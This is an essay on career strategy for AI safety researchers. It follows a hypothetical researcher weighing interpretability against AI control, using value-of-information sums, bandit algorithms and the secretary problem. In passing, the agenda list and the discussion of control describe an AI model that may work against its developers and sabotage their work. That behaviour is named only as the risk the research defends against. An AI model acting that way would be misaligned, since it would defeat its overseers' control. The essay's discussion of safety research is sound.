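# Exploring and specialising in AI safety research careers

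## The choice an AI safety researcher faces

AI safety research is technical work that aims to stop AI systems from causing large unintended harm. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, Arb Research's yearly survey of the field, uses roughly that definition and leaves out policy, strategy and most work on deliberate misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, has a broader scope. It covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. The people who do the technical work are mostly scientists and engineers at AI companies, universities and nonprofits.

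Researchers divide the field into agendas. An agenda is a line of work with its own problem, its own methods and its own theory of how it reduces risk. Arb's survey lists dozens, but six are enough to follow an argument about careers:

- Interpretability: working out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, instead of judging it by its outputs alone.
- Evaluations: testing whether a model has a dangerous ability, or a tendency to use one.
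- Scalable oversight: finding ways for people to supervise AI systems that may be better than they are at the task in question.
- AI control: assuming that a model may be working against its developers, and setting up procedures that get useful work out of it while blocking sabotage.
- Robustness: keeping a model's behaviour steady when its inputs are unfamiliar or somebody is attacking it.
- Agent foundations: clearing up, with mathematics and philosophy, what agency and decisions are, as groundwork for making very capable systems safe.

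The agendas are at different stages. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people already apply control techniques to AI agents as they run, while nobody has documented a leading AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production. (Labs do increasingly have AI systems oversee other AI systems, as Bengio and colleagues note. What seems to be missing is use of the protocols that researchers designed for the purpose.)

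The daily work differs too. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, places the field on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers spend their days programming and running experiments on current models, while theoretical researchers prove theorems and reason about systems that nobody has built yet. There are fewer theoretical jobs. Agent foundations is theoretical and the other five are mostly empirical, so a person can move among those five without retraining completely.

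### Where the choices come

A newcomer's first choice is a project. 80,000 Hours suggests replicating published papers, or reading about a topic for 10 to 100 hours and then spending about as long trying to come up with new ideas about it. Someone who picks badly loses only a few weeks and usually learns some programming along the way.

A fellowship is a bigger step. MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, will run its next one for twelve weeks from January to April 2027, with a stipend of $6,400 a month and mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, among others. MATS accepts technical people who have never worked in machine learning. According to its *Summer 2026* page, each stream gathers fellows and mentors around a shared research agenda, so applicants who rank mentors are in effect ranking agendas, often before they have worked on any of them.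 Fellows can then apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS accepted roughly 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts. A fellow can therefore spend more than a year in one area without deliberately choosing to. Anthropic runs a similar programme, which more than 200 fellows have joined since early 2025, in areas that include scalable oversight, control and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a neural network's internal workings).

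The next choice is between a PhD and a job. A PhD takes four to six years. It is close to the default for aspiring research leads, who propose projects and set direction, but much less necessary for contributors, who mainly carry out the research. 80,000 Hours warns that PhD students easily get stuck with a thesis topic they do not believe in. It also notes that they can do useful safety work during the PhD and can drop out if circumstances change.

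Later in her career, no application round forces a researcher to decide whether to change agendas. The question tends to come up when a project ends, or when she notices that she has stopped recommending her own area to newcomers. Many researchers probably stay with their current agenda by default.

Ruth is an imaginary researcher who has reached this point. She is 27 and has a degree in mathematics. Two years ago she took a fellowship in mechanistic interpretability, stayed for the extension, and then joined a nonprofit as a contributor on its interpretability team. She has two papers, one of which other people use. A group that works on AI control has now offered her a six-month placement, and her employer has agreed to keep her post open. From what she knows now, Ruth thinks she would do slightly more good by staying where she is. But she has worked in interpretability and only read about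 control, so she could be greatly overestimating or underestimating the good she would do in control.

### Exploring and exploiting

Someone who moves to a strange town for a year and eats out every Friday will have about fifty dinners out. In the first month it makes sense to try a new restaurant each week, since they can return to a good one for the rest of the year. On the last Friday it makes sense to go back to their favourite, because they would have no later dinners on which to use a discovery. On each Friday in between, they have to choose between a restaurant they know is good and the risk of a worse meal to find out about another one.

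Exploring means choosing an option mainly to learn about it. Exploiting means choosing the option that looks best on present evidence and building on it. "Exploiting" is a technical term and implies no criticism; when discussing careers, people more often say "specialising", and 80,000 Hours says "settling". For Ruth, exploring means spending six months on control mainly to learn how good the area is and how good she is at it. Exploiting means spending another year on interpretability, building on her two papers. The options differ in their main purpose, but each involves some of the other. Ruth would do some real control research during the placement, and she would also learn something about interpretability from another year of working on it.

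The restaurant comparison has an important flaw, because a researcher improves with every year she stays in an area, while eating at the same restaurant every week does not make the food better. Career advisers use the term "career capital" for what she builds up. 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* defines it as the skills, connections, credentials and financial resources that help a person have more impact later. *Our new series on building skills* (2024), also from 80,000 Hours, splits it into five parts, one of which is character. For a salaried researcher like Ruth, the most relevant parts are skills, contacts, credentials and reputation. Some of hers would come with her to the control team, since she writes good experimental code and can tell a real effect from noise. Her knowledge of the tools for analysing a model's internal activity would help less, and few people in control know her name.

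Her decision also depends on the number of Fridays left, which nobody can tell her. In AI safety, a person's timelines are their beliefs about when AI will reach some stated level, expressed as a spread of probabilities over dates. The level has to be stated because AI that automates AI research and AI that outperforms people at most tasks could arrive years apart. The spread matters because two people who both answer "2035" may give very different chances to 2028. Ruth's own spread is wide enough that neither 2029 nor 2050 would astonish her.

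### Who gives advice, and what they advise

The best-known adviser is 80,000 Hours, which publishes guides, runs a job board and talks to people one to one. Its *Career exploration* addresses this problem and recommends that people approach their careers as a scientist approaches experiments. Fellowship programmes such as MATS also give advice, partly through their mentors and partly through what they choose to fund. Senior researchers write posts for newcomers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and some of them rank the research agendas.

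The common advice is to try several areas early, while you know least about what suits you and have the most years left to use what you learn. The advice is then to commit to the one where you could do outstanding work, and to leave quickly if it goes only moderately well.

This is still current. The new edition of the 80,000 Hours book came out in May 2026. In *80,000 Hours is coming to bookstores in May*, Bella and 80000_Hours (2026) announced fuller advice on exploration and listed a chapter called "When Should You Settle?"

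Ruth has some reason to be careful in applying the advice on exploration, because it deals with whole careers. One of its case studies is Jess, a maths and philosophy graduate who spent several months in finance, confirmed that she disliked it, tried different kinds of work, including nonprofits, and ended up in a psychology PhD on how policymakers decide. Finance and psychology research are so different that a few months is enough to notice. It is an open question whether the same reasoning holds for a choice between interpretability and control, which share tools, employers and often an office. The advisers are not all neutral, either. A mentor who runs an interpretability stream needs people to work on interpretability, and senior researchers mostly hold the opinions that led them to their own agendas. Ruth still has reason to listen to them because they know the work best, but she should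 expect the advice she gets to depend on whom she asks.

### Why this is not an ordinary job search

Ruth is trying to maximise her impact, which is harder to compare between jobs than salary. The differences may also be larger. 80,000 Hours argues that some careers do 10 or 100 times as much good as others, and that moving from very good to excellent might add only a little to a person's own wellbeing while multiplying their impact by ten. If anything similar is true of research agendas, choosing well matters far more to Ruth than to someone choosing between two similar salaries. Her work could also do harm. 80,000 Hours treats this risk as the most important downside of the career, and notes that researchers sometimes believe a colleague's technical strategy makes catastrophe more likely. What Ruth adds to an area also depends on who else would do the work if she did not.

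A safety researcher will also struggle to tell whether she has succeeded. Interpretability has a large literature, yet Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* to answer whether understanding how models work makes them safer at all. They think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the crucial failures that other methods miss, and they list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of the approach. Control has a similar problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a proposed structure for arguing that control measures make a powerful, possibly misaligned system safe to deploy, but no completed argument of that kind. Robustness is easier to measure, but *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that it is often necessary for safety without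 being sufficient.

Researchers fall back on things they can count, such as publications. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship, which is good evidence that they can do research but much weaker evidence that the research will prevent a disaster. Asking experts doesn't settle the question either, since 80,000 Hours reports that people in the field "strongly disagree" about what will work and that a researcher can expect to find somebody who thinks her project is useless whatever she picks. Six months working on AI control would tell a researcher more about whether she can do the work than about whether it matters.

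Ordinary career planning assumes that a good choice will have three or four decades to make up for the time spent searching for it. AI safety researchers may not have that long. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Benjamin Todd, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described three scenarios ranging from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest. Todd recounts in *I'm publishing a book* that some people jokingly told him to rename it "8,000 Hours" because so little time might be left. The organisation kept the old title, in part because it does not regard short timelines as certain. If short timelines are right, though, the usual reason for exploring early loses some of its force, since a researcher of 27 may have no more years to use what she learns than one of 50. Each month spent on a trial would also take up a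 larger share of the time left.

Ruth needs to know several things before she answers the control team. How valuable would it be to learn that control suits her better, given that she may well learn the opposite? How much can six months show about her fit for an area, and how much about the area itself? What would she lose by moving, and would the loss be temporary, judging by the careers of scientists who changed fields? How should a wide spread of timelines affect whether she does a trial and how long it lasts? Many other people face some form of this choice. Even if each of them reasons sensibly from the same evidence and advice, they may all end up in the same two or three agendas, and it is not obvious who would be responsible for noticing.

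## The value of information and the advice to try several areas early

If Ruth had reliable estimates behind her preference for interpretability, she could turn the control team down today. But six months there might show her that she had badly misjudged control, while she still has years left to act on the discovery. Decision theorists call the expected worth of such a discovery the value of information, and it is the reason for the advice to try several areas early.

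### What a trial is worth

80,000 Hours splits the value of a job into three parts:

Contribution to long-term impact = immediate impact + career capital + information value

Besides its immediate impact, which is the good a person does in the job itself, a job has information value, which is the expected gain from being able to choose better afterwards. 80,000 Hours estimates information value by multiplying the chance of discovering a path better than the current best guess by how much better that path would be. Someone who achieves nothing in a job and quits after a year can therefore still benefit overall if that year saves her from spending ten more on the wrong path.

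Advisers disagree about how much each part of the formula should count. *The career and the community* (2019), a post for members of the effective altruism movement, argues that most of them should spend their first few working years building career capital rather than doing good, though its author admits that many of the claims are unsubstantiated. A job can also build career capital but provide little information. People who have no idea what to do often consider a few years in accounting or consulting, which would teach them useful things. But 80,000 Hours points out that most of them are already fairly sure they don't want to do that work for life, so they would learn little about what they do want.

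A trial has high information value only when the option might turn out much better than the current best guess, the person is unsure whether it will, and she could find out fairly quickly by trying it. If she already knew that control was better, she should move to it without a trial.

80,000 Hours recommends doing most of this exploring early, partly because young researchers have more years left in their careers and know less about their options. Trying an area is also easier for them, because employers expect young people to move and offer them internships. But a 50-year-old who has just left a long corporate career may know as little about his options as a graduate does, and 80,000 Hours thinks he might do well to start exploring again.

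### Ruth's choice with numbers

Suppose Ruth knows she would produce 1 unit of good a year in interpretability (area A). In control (area B), there is a 0.2 probability that she turns out to be very good and produces 3 units a year, and otherwise she produces 0.4. Her average in B is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.92, so A looks slightly better, as she thought. She can also take a one-year trial in B, which produces nothing but tells her for certain which case she is in. Her real offer is for six months, but a year keeps the sums simple. She expects ten working years to matter.

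- If she stays in A, she produces 10 units.
- If she moves to B without a trial, she can expect 9.2.
- If she takes the trial, she has nine years left. With probability 0.2 she spends them in B and produces 27, and with probability 0.8 she goes back to A and produces 9. Her average is 0.2 × 27 + 0.8 × 9 = 12.6, or 1.4 units a year for nine years.

So the trial is worth 2.6 units more than staying, even though B looks worse on average, because Ruth can leave if B turns out badly. That option removes the 0.4 from the calculation and leaves only the 3.

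Four times out of five, though, she ends up with 9 units instead of 10. Anyone who judges trials by their outcomes will conclude that most were mistakes, and the researchers who went back to their old area will have done a year less work there.

The example also shows why each of the three conditions matters. If B's good case were worth 1.2 units a year instead of 3, the trial would give 9.4 units, which is less than staying. If she were certain that B would give her 0.92 units a year, she would learn nothing from a trial and lose a year. If the trial took three years, it would give 1.4 × 7 = 9.8 units, again less than staying. Trying B early also gains her more, since the same one-year trial is worth an extra 10.6 units if she has thirty years ahead of her and 2.6 if she has ten.

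With B's good case at 3, the trial still breaks even when the chance of that case is only about 1 in 18, so the answer's fragility doesn't come from my choosing odd numbers.

Some of the other assumptions understate the trial's value. Ruth would do real control research during the placement, and if she produced B's average output that year, her total would rise to about 13.5. Others overstate it, since a real trial would leave her with some doubt, and she might be slightly less skilled at interpretability when she returned to it.

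### Is a better path worth half a career?

80,000 Hours uses the same logic to make a much bolder claim. If exploring let someone find a path twice as good as their current best guess, it would in theory be worth spending up to half a career on the search. The arithmetic is right as far as it goes. In a forty-year career, a person who finds the better path after twenty years breaks even, because twenty years at double the output equal forty at the ordinary rate.

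The condition is that the search succeeds, and nobody can know that in advance. Call the chance of success p and the share of the career spent searching s, and suppose that the search itself produces nothing. A successful searcher works for the remaining 1 − s at double output, and an unsuccessful one goes back to the old path. The expected total is (1 − s)(1 + p), measured in careers on the old path, and it equals 1 when

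s = p / (1 + p)

If success is certain, this gives the half that 80,000 Hours quotes. At p = 0.5 it gives a third, and at p = 0.2 a sixth, which is less than seven years of a forty-year career. Even a search of that length gains the searcher nothing on average, so it is an upper limit and a poor target.

For a path k times as good, p(k − 1) replaces p in the formula. For Ruth, k = 3 and p = 0.2, which gives two sevenths, or just under three of her ten years, so a three-year trial came out slightly worse than staying. When k is large, a search can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. 80,000 Hours also suggests that ten years of searching would be worth it for a path that does ten times as much good. With thirty years left to use the discovery, that search breaks even at a 1 in 27 chance of success.

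The argument for trying several areas early depends mainly on how much better the best available path is likely to be. A tenfold difference in value is more plausible between finance and a neglected research field than between two AI safety agendas, and nobody has measured the difference between agendas well. A researcher who thinks there is a one in five chance that control is twice as valuable as interpretability has reason to spend months finding out, but not a decade.

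### Two ways to explore

80,000 Hours recommends two strategies, and usually suggests starting with the "upside" strategy. A person ranks her options by how much good she would do in each if things went unusually well, say in the best 10% of scenarios. She tries the top option, stays if it is going well, and otherwise moves to the next. At the very start of a career she might consider the best 5% of scenarios. If nothing works out, she can widen that to 20%, and eventually rank her options by how much good she actually expects to do in each.

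In Ruth's example, the strategy sends her to control, because control gives 3 units a year in its best 10% of scenarios, while interpretability gives 1 in every scenario. Suppose she also knows of a third area, C, with the same odds as B. If B fails, she has nine years left, and C is still worth trying. Trying B and then, if necessary, C gives her 14.4 units on average, compared with 12.6 if she tries only B.

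The idea resembles a family of algorithms for what computer scientists call the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines that pay out at different unknown rates, and has to decide which to play in order to win as much as possible. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Brian Christian on computer science algorithms that tackle fundamental and universal problems*, published an interview in which Robert Wiblin and Benjamin Todd asked Christian, co-author of *Algorithms to Live By*, what this could teach people about careers. Much of the interview is about one method, the upper confidence bound. The gambler gives each machine a score and plays the one with the highest:

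score = average payout so far + √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the number of plays on all the machines and n is the number on this one. Suppose one machine has paid out on 60% of 400 plays and another on 50% of 100 plays. The scores are about 0.78 and 0.85, so the gambler plays the second machine. Its record is worse, but she knows less about it and it could still be the better one. As she plays it, n grows and the bonus shrinks. If it really is worse, she soon goes back to the first machine.

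Christian calls this "the rational case for optimism". The method also guarantees that, over a long run of plays, the gambler's losses compared with somebody who knew the best machine from the start grow only logarithmically. If she explored for a fixed period and then committed to one machine, her losses would grow in proportion to the number of plays, because there would always be some chance that she had chosen the wrong one.

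The guarantee is of limited use to Ruth, however, because it concerns very long runs, and Todd reckoned in the interview that a career has only ten or twenty pulls of the lever. The gambler also sees each result at once, loses at most a dollar, and can switch machines for free. Researchers can wait years for feedback, and Todd pointed out that someone who burns out in a job ends up worse off than before she took it. Christian answered that people tend to exaggerate the downside. When a friend of his at Google wanted to leave for a startup, the friend's manager admitted that he would happily take him back if it failed. Ruth is in a similar position because her employer has promised to keep her post open. 80,000 Hours recommends the strategy only for people with a backup plan, and advises extra care in fields where a beginner can easily make things worse.

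A more technical weakness is that a cut-off at the best 10% of scenarios ignores any rarer outcome, however good. If control offered Ruth a 4% chance of producing 10 units a year, she would see only the 0.4 at the cut-off and stay where she was, although a trial would give her 12.2 units on average. It is safer to consider the size of the best outcome as well as its place in the ranking.

The other strategy is to plan to try several paths before choosing between them, in an order that sets the person back as little as possible. 80,000 Hours describes a common pattern of taking a gap year, doing internships during university, trying something unusual for a year or two after graduating, and then going to graduate school, which "resets" the person onto a standard track. *How to explore in your career*, an older 80,000 Hours post, adds that people can make "little bets", such as a one-week trial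 or part-time work in a new area. When two options look equal, it helps to start with the one that is easier to leave. The usual example is working in business before nonprofits.

The order in which someone tries different options matters most in careers with what 80,000 Hours calls an "elevator" structure, where people who leave have trouble returning. Its main example is academia, although it notes that re-entry is easier in computer science, the field many AI safety researchers would return to. A mathematician who wants to try both a safety fellowship and a PhD should therefore probably do the fellowship first, since three months away before a PhD would set her back very little.

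Todd seems to have changed his mind about which strategy should come first. In the 2018 interview he said that the 80,000 Hours career guide advised uncertain people to try several things over a few years, and that Christian's book had made him wonder whether they should go straight for whatever was plausibly best. 80,000 Hours first published its article on settling in September 2021, and the current text says that trying an upside path right away is usually better if the person can identify one. Planning to sample several paths delays any commitment for years. Sampling suits people who are very uncertain and near the start of their careers, so it fits a student choosing among six agendas better than Ruth.

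### The secretary problem

Neither strategy includes a rule for when to stop looking. The best-known mathematical answer comes from the secretary problem, also called the marriage problem. In American Scientist's *Knowing When to Stop*, a person wants to marry the best of 100 candidates, whom she interviews in random order. After each interview she must marry that candidate or lose him forever, and if she reaches the hundredth she has to marry him.

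The best method is to reject the first 37% of candidates and then accept the first one who beats all of them. Suppose someone rejects the first xn of n candidates. If the best candidate is in a later position k, they accept that candidate only if the best of the k − 1 earlier candidates was among the first xn, since otherwise they would have stopped sooner. This has probability xn/(k − 1). Averaged over every position the best candidate could have, the chance of success for large n is x ln(1/x). This is highest at x = 1/e, about 0.37, where the chance of success is also 1/e.

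Popular writing often applies the result directly to jobs. The World Economic Forum's *Looking for the ideal job?* (2016) says the best option is the one found 37% of the way through the search, but the rule is to reject the first 37% and then take the first option better than all those before it. Over a forty-year career, a 22-year-old graduate following the rule would turn down every path until she was almost 37, including one she was brilliant at.

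*Optimal Choice* (2016) lists the assumptions behind the 37% rule, using flat-hunting as its example. Most of them don't hold for careers, and several of the differences mean that a person should explore less than the 37% the rule recommends.

The searcher in the puzzle counts the second best as no better than the worst, but Ruth would be delighted with the second-best agenda. *Secretary Problem Variant Deep Dive* describes a version by Bearden in which candidates have scores between 0 and 1 and the aim is a high expected score. Bearden's solution is to pass over roughly the first √n candidates, so about 10 out of 100 instead of 37.

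The puzzle also assumes that interviews are free. Crews, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Opportunity costs in the game of best choice*, identify this assumption and weight the outcomes to allow for the cost of interviewing. Christian gives the example of a house sale. If offers are spread evenly between $400,000 and $500,000 and waiting for each extra offer costs the seller $2,000, she should accept anything above $480,000. If waiting costs $10,000 per offer, the threshold falls to about $455,000, and above $50,000 she should take the first offer.

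In the puzzle, the searcher can only compare candidates with those she has already met. If she can see how each one scores against the whole field, her chance of getting the best rises from 37% to 58%, and she can accept the very first if he is exceptional. Researchers know something about their options before they start, from reading and from talking to people in the area. Unlike the searcher, they can also choose the order in which they try their options, and the upside strategy relies on this.

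However, a rejected candidate in the secretary problem is gone for good, while people sometimes return to an old job, and this favours a longer search. If the searcher has a 50% chance of getting a rejected candidate back, the optimal looking phase rises to 61% of the search. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Secretary Problem and Academic Careers* makes a similar argument about research careers, where every option that a person has seen and not taken becomes a fallback, which justifies a longer search. It adds that a searcher who can keep a shortlist of three to five until the end can have a better than 90% chance of choosing the best.

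### Why 5 to 20%

80,000 Hours weighs these considerations in a footnote and concludes that 37% is too much. It thinks that the drawbacks of searching and the change of aim lower the figure significantly, that the possibility of returning raises it but probably not by enough to offset this, and that prior knowledge lowers it a little further. It also notes that people become more productive with experience, so they give up less by exploring early, while good done sooner is worth more, which shortens the period worth planning for. It concludes that spending 5 to 20% of a career with exploration as a top priority "seems reasonable" for people focused on impact, which is 2 to 8 years of a forty-year career.

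The footnote gives the direction of each of these adjustments but not its size, so the range is a considered judgement rather than the output of a formula. For more detail, the footnote refers readers to an analysis of the secretary problem and career choice by the pseudonymous blogger Applied Divinity Studies.

A rough calculation suggests that the judgement is about right. In it, a forty-year career consists of sixteen jobs of two and a half years each. Each job has a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a person earns that value for as long as she holds the job. She can tell only whether a job is the best so far, and she can't return to an earlier one. She tries some number of jobs, then stays in the next one that is better than all of them.

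| Jobs she lets go by | Years | Expected total (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| 6 (the 37% rule) | 15 | 9.5 |

The best policy is to spend five years looking, but anything from two and a half to seven and a half years is almost as good, so the exact figure matters little. The 37% rule gives a total about an eighth below the best, which still beats settling in the first job. She should search longer if a few jobs were far better than the rest or if she could return to an old one, and settle sooner if her work got better with every year in the same job.

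The calculation is about different careers drawn at random from everything a person might do, so applying it to agendas that share tools and methods is questionable. Ruth has also used some of her 2 to 8 years already, depending on how she counts.

### When did the exploring begin?

An aspiring alignment researcher described this problem in a forum comment. His median estimate was 15 years until dangerously capable AI, so by the 37% rule he could explore for five or six years before he had to "sit down" with the hard problems. But he had already spent eight months learning and doing research, and before that he had worked as a software engineer. If the engineering counted as exploration, he was 4 years into a 19-year search and had about three years left. If his computer science degree counted too, he was 8 years into a 23-year search and should commit in less than a year.

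Under each of these answers, he has the same skills, the same knowledge of alignment and the same 15 years ahead of him. In the secretary problem, the starting point is given, because the candidates come from one known pool and the search begins with the first interview. Christian suggests counting earlier experience by putting the old candidates at the front of the new queue, which works for an employer who interviews for the same post twice. But the commenter's years of software engineering taught him something about whether he likes programming, and almost nothing about whether he would be better at interpretability or agent foundations.

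Ruth's calculation doesn't have this difficulty, because it contains no term for years already spent. Whatever she learned in the fellowship is in her estimates for A and B, and all that remains is to ask what a further trial might change and how many years she would have to use it. Anyone tempted by the 37% rule would do better to ask that. (The commenter also treated his median as a fixed deadline, which raises separate difficulties.)

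*How much career exploration is enough?* offers a simpler test, because the exact value of information is hard to calculate robustly. A person can track how often new information changes her mind about which option is best, and stop exploring when it no longer does. This fits the definition of information value, since information that can't change a decision has no value for that decision. But the test fails for someone who talks only to colleagues on her own team, because her mind will stop changing very quickly and she will stop exploring too early.

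### Do people explore too little?

The advice to explore more is useful only if people would otherwise explore too little, and the evidence for that is thin. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Christian described a 1960s laboratory experiment in which Amos Tversky gave people a box with two lights. One light came on 60% of the time and the other 40%. In each of 1,000 rounds, people could either watch which light came on or bet on one without seeing the result. The best plan was to watch for 38 rounds and bet on the more frequent light for the other 962. On average people watched 505 times, so they explored far too much.

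Wiblin thought he could learn nothing about real life from the experiment. Watching earned the subjects nothing, whereas a person who tries a job does some useful work in it. The subjects may not have believed that the odds were fixed, and pressing a button 962 times without learning the result is extremely boring. These are good objections, and Christian accepted them.

The evidence that people stick with things too long comes from Steven Levitt's randomised study, which 80,000 Hours cites in favour of quitting. Levitt recruited people who couldn't decide about a major change in their lives, and 22,500 of them let a coin toss settle it. Those who made a change on an important question reported gaining 2.2 points of happiness out of 10, though 80,000 Hours wouldn't be surprised if a replication found a smaller effect. The study also measured happiness, not quality of work, and included only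 people who were already undecided. It therefore gives Ruth a reason to move if she is undecided, but little reason to do so if she clearly prefers to stay.

### Options that are not on the list

All of these calculations begin with a list of options. Ruth's list has two: interpretability, because she took a fellowship in it, and control, because a team happened to write to her. If she never hears of area C, with its 14.4 units, she will try B and settle for 12.6 without knowing that she missed a better option. An option missing from her list has no probability or payoff to put into the formula for information value, so the formula gives her no reason to look for it.

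80,000 Hours replies that people should include one or two "wildcards", options well outside their normal experience. Todd learned Chinese in China before university with no particular use in mind, and it later helped him to work with an expert on projects about China and the West. The older post suggests that scientists do something artistic and vice versa. In support, 80,000 Hours points out that many exploration algorithms have a random element, which stops them from settling on an option that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

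Christian explained how this works in simulated annealing, a method that engineers at IBM used to lay out chips. The program makes small changes to a design and keeps the improvements. It also keeps some changes that make the design worse, often at first and then less often. A bad change sometimes leads to a better design that improvements alone would not have reached.

A computer can make an enormous number of such changes using very little compute, but Ruth will have perhaps ten or twenty jobs in her whole career. A job picked at random would probably be a poor one, and 80,000 Hours doesn't recommend literally picking at random. The wildcard is a sensible response to the objection because it allows for the list being incomplete. But it doesn't really answer the objection, because the person still has to guess how much of her time to spend on what is missing.

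Adding areas to the list takes much less time than trying them at random. Ruth could spend a fortnight reading about agendas she has never considered and talking to one person in each, then put the most promising through the same calculation as control. Wiblin said in the interview that 80,000 Hours was confident that people don't list enough options, but found it harder to say whether they do too many internships or too few.

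## Personal fit and what a trial can reveal about it

When Ruth estimated the value of a trial, she assumed that she would produce either 3 or 0.4 units of good a year in AI control. The research area is equally important in both cases, so the difference comes from how well she would do the work, which career advisers call personal fit.

### Personal fit as a multiplier

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* contains an exact definition. A person's fit for a job is the ratio between how productive she would be in it in the long term and the average productivity of the other people who are likely to take it. Someone with a fit of 2 would get twice as much done as the usual person in the job. 80,000 Hours then multiplies:

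total impact = average impact of the option × personal fit

It treats career capital in the same way. Suppose the average control researcher produces 1.5 units of good a year and the average interpretability researcher 0.8. Ruth produces 1 unit in interpretability, so her fit there is 1.25. In control, her fit would be 2 if things went well and about 0.27 if they didn't, and her expected fit is about 0.6. She should expect to be a below-average control researcher, but to do almost as much good in control as in interpretability, because the average control researcher does more good.

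Her fit can change even if her own ability stays the same, because the ratio is relative to other people in the job. If ten brilliant researchers joined control, the average impact there would rise, her fit would fall by the same factor, and the product of the two would stay the same. If she compares only her fit in two areas, she will tend to favour the one with weaker competition, so she also needs to estimate the average impact in each.

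Fit is defined over the long term, so it can differ from present skill. Ruth would be slower than her colleagues for her first weeks in control however well it suited her. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* therefore recommends comparing a person's rate of improvement with that of people who have similar experience. Enjoyment affects fit, because few people spend ten years on work they dislike, but plenty of people enjoy work they are mediocre at. 80,000 Hours thinks a lack of excitement should give a person pause, but doesn't regard excitement as a reliable predictor of success. Fit is also separate from the importance of an area, which belongs to the other factor in the formula. Someone could be an excellent fit for an agenda that reduces no risk.

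The EA Forum's reference entry *Personal fit* describes fit as a person's absolute advantage in a job. When people can coordinate, comparative advantage also matters, so someone may help the group most in a job that fits her less well.

Ruth's fit also depends partly on her colleagues. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which star investment analysts tended to fall in the rankings after another firm poached them, which suggests their old teams had helped them succeed. (Some would probably have fallen anyway, since firms tend to poach analysts after their best years.) Ruth may owe some of her 1.25 in interpretability to her present colleagues.

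### How much one person's fit varies

A trial is a worthwhile way to learn about personal fit when a person's fit differs a lot between areas and is hard to predict, and the trial would reveal it.

There is good evidence that people in the same field differ enormously in how much they contribute. In the study of expert performance that 80,000 Hours relies on, the top 10% of people in a field made about half of the contributions and the bottom 50% made about 15%, so the average member of the top tenth produced nearly 17 times as much as the average member of the bottom half. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some of the gap is luck, because two equally skilled researchers can choose equally promising questions and one question can turn out to be much easier than the other.

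But Ruth is choosing between research areas. If most of the gap between people comes from general traits, such as intelligence, energy and care, then someone who is good at interpretability will usually be good at control too, and a trial would teach her little.

There is much less evidence about how one person's performance varies between fields. Economists who modelled the best time for students to specialise estimated that working in the field of their comparative advantage accounts for up to 20% of well-matched workers' earnings, far less than a 17-fold difference. Earnings probably understate differences in output, since employers rarely pay their best researcher 17 times as much as a typical one. But the estimate is about whole fields of study, and Ruth's fit probably varies less among the five empirical agendas than between any of them and agent foundations.

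Ruth's trial is worthwhile only if control might suit her far better than interpretability does. The increase from 0.4 to 3 units is a factor of 7.5, which seems optimistic for two neighbouring agendas.

### Predicting fit without trying the work

Employers have a strong incentive to predict who will do well, and researchers have studied their methods for a century. 80,000 Hours reproduces the results of a 2022 reanalysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues, who argued that earlier work had adjusted the correlations between these methods and job performance too far upwards. Structured interviews had the highest correlation, at 0.42, followed by tests of job knowledge at 0.40 and samples of the work at 0.33. Unstructured interviews, the method closest to trusting one's gut, had a correlation of 0.19, and years of relevant experience had the lowest, at 0.07.

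With a correlation of 0.42, an employer who compares two applicants using the best method will pick the stronger one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, assuming scores and performance follow bell curves. These figures cover only the first couple of years in a job, and 80,000 Hours expects predictions over longer periods to be less accurate.

The studies may still understate what Ruth can predict. They covered people who had applied for the job, and most obviously unsuited people never applied, which lowers the correlations. Ruth also knows things about herself that an interviewer can't see. But intuition becomes reliable only with quick feedback, plenty of practice and a stable environment, and a person choosing a research agenda has none of these.

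So fit does seem hard to predict, but the same table weakens the case for short trials. A work sample is a miniature trial, in which a candidate does a small piece of the job and an assessor grades it, and it predicts performance slightly worse than a good interview. People should trust a trial more than a conversation with someone who hires for the role only if the trial is much longer than a work sample, or much closer to the real work.

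### Learning about a match by working

The economist Boyan Jovanovic gave the standard account of such learning in 1979. At the start, neither worker nor employer knows how well they suit each other. They learn this from the worker's monthly output, which depends partly on the match and partly on chance, and the worker leaves if her estimate of the match falls far enough. A new worker has reason to stay despite a mediocre estimate, since the job may still prove much better than it looks, but after ten years that estimate is almost certainly right. This implies that people leave jobs mostly in the first few years and that those who remain are well matched.

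In 1984 Robert Miller extended this reasoning to the choice of an occupation. A young worker gains by trying the more uncertain occupations first, which is the logic of the upside strategy.

People who leave jobs mostly do so in the early years, but this is poor evidence that they are learning how well the job suits them. Even without such learning, they build up skills that are useful only in their present job, so each year they have more to lose by leaving. *Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud, 2009) studies a setting in which the two explanations predict opposite results.

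English students applied to university for a particular subject while they were still at school, and most universities made anyone who changed subject start again. Scottish students spent two years on several subjects before choosing one. Both groups then entered much the same labour market. If a degree mainly builds skills, the Scots should be more likely to take jobs unrelated to their subject, because they have studied it for less time and lose less by leaving it. If students also learn from their courses what suits them, and this effect is large enough, the English should be more likely to take unrelated jobs, because they chose knowing less and more of them will find that their subject doesn't suit them.

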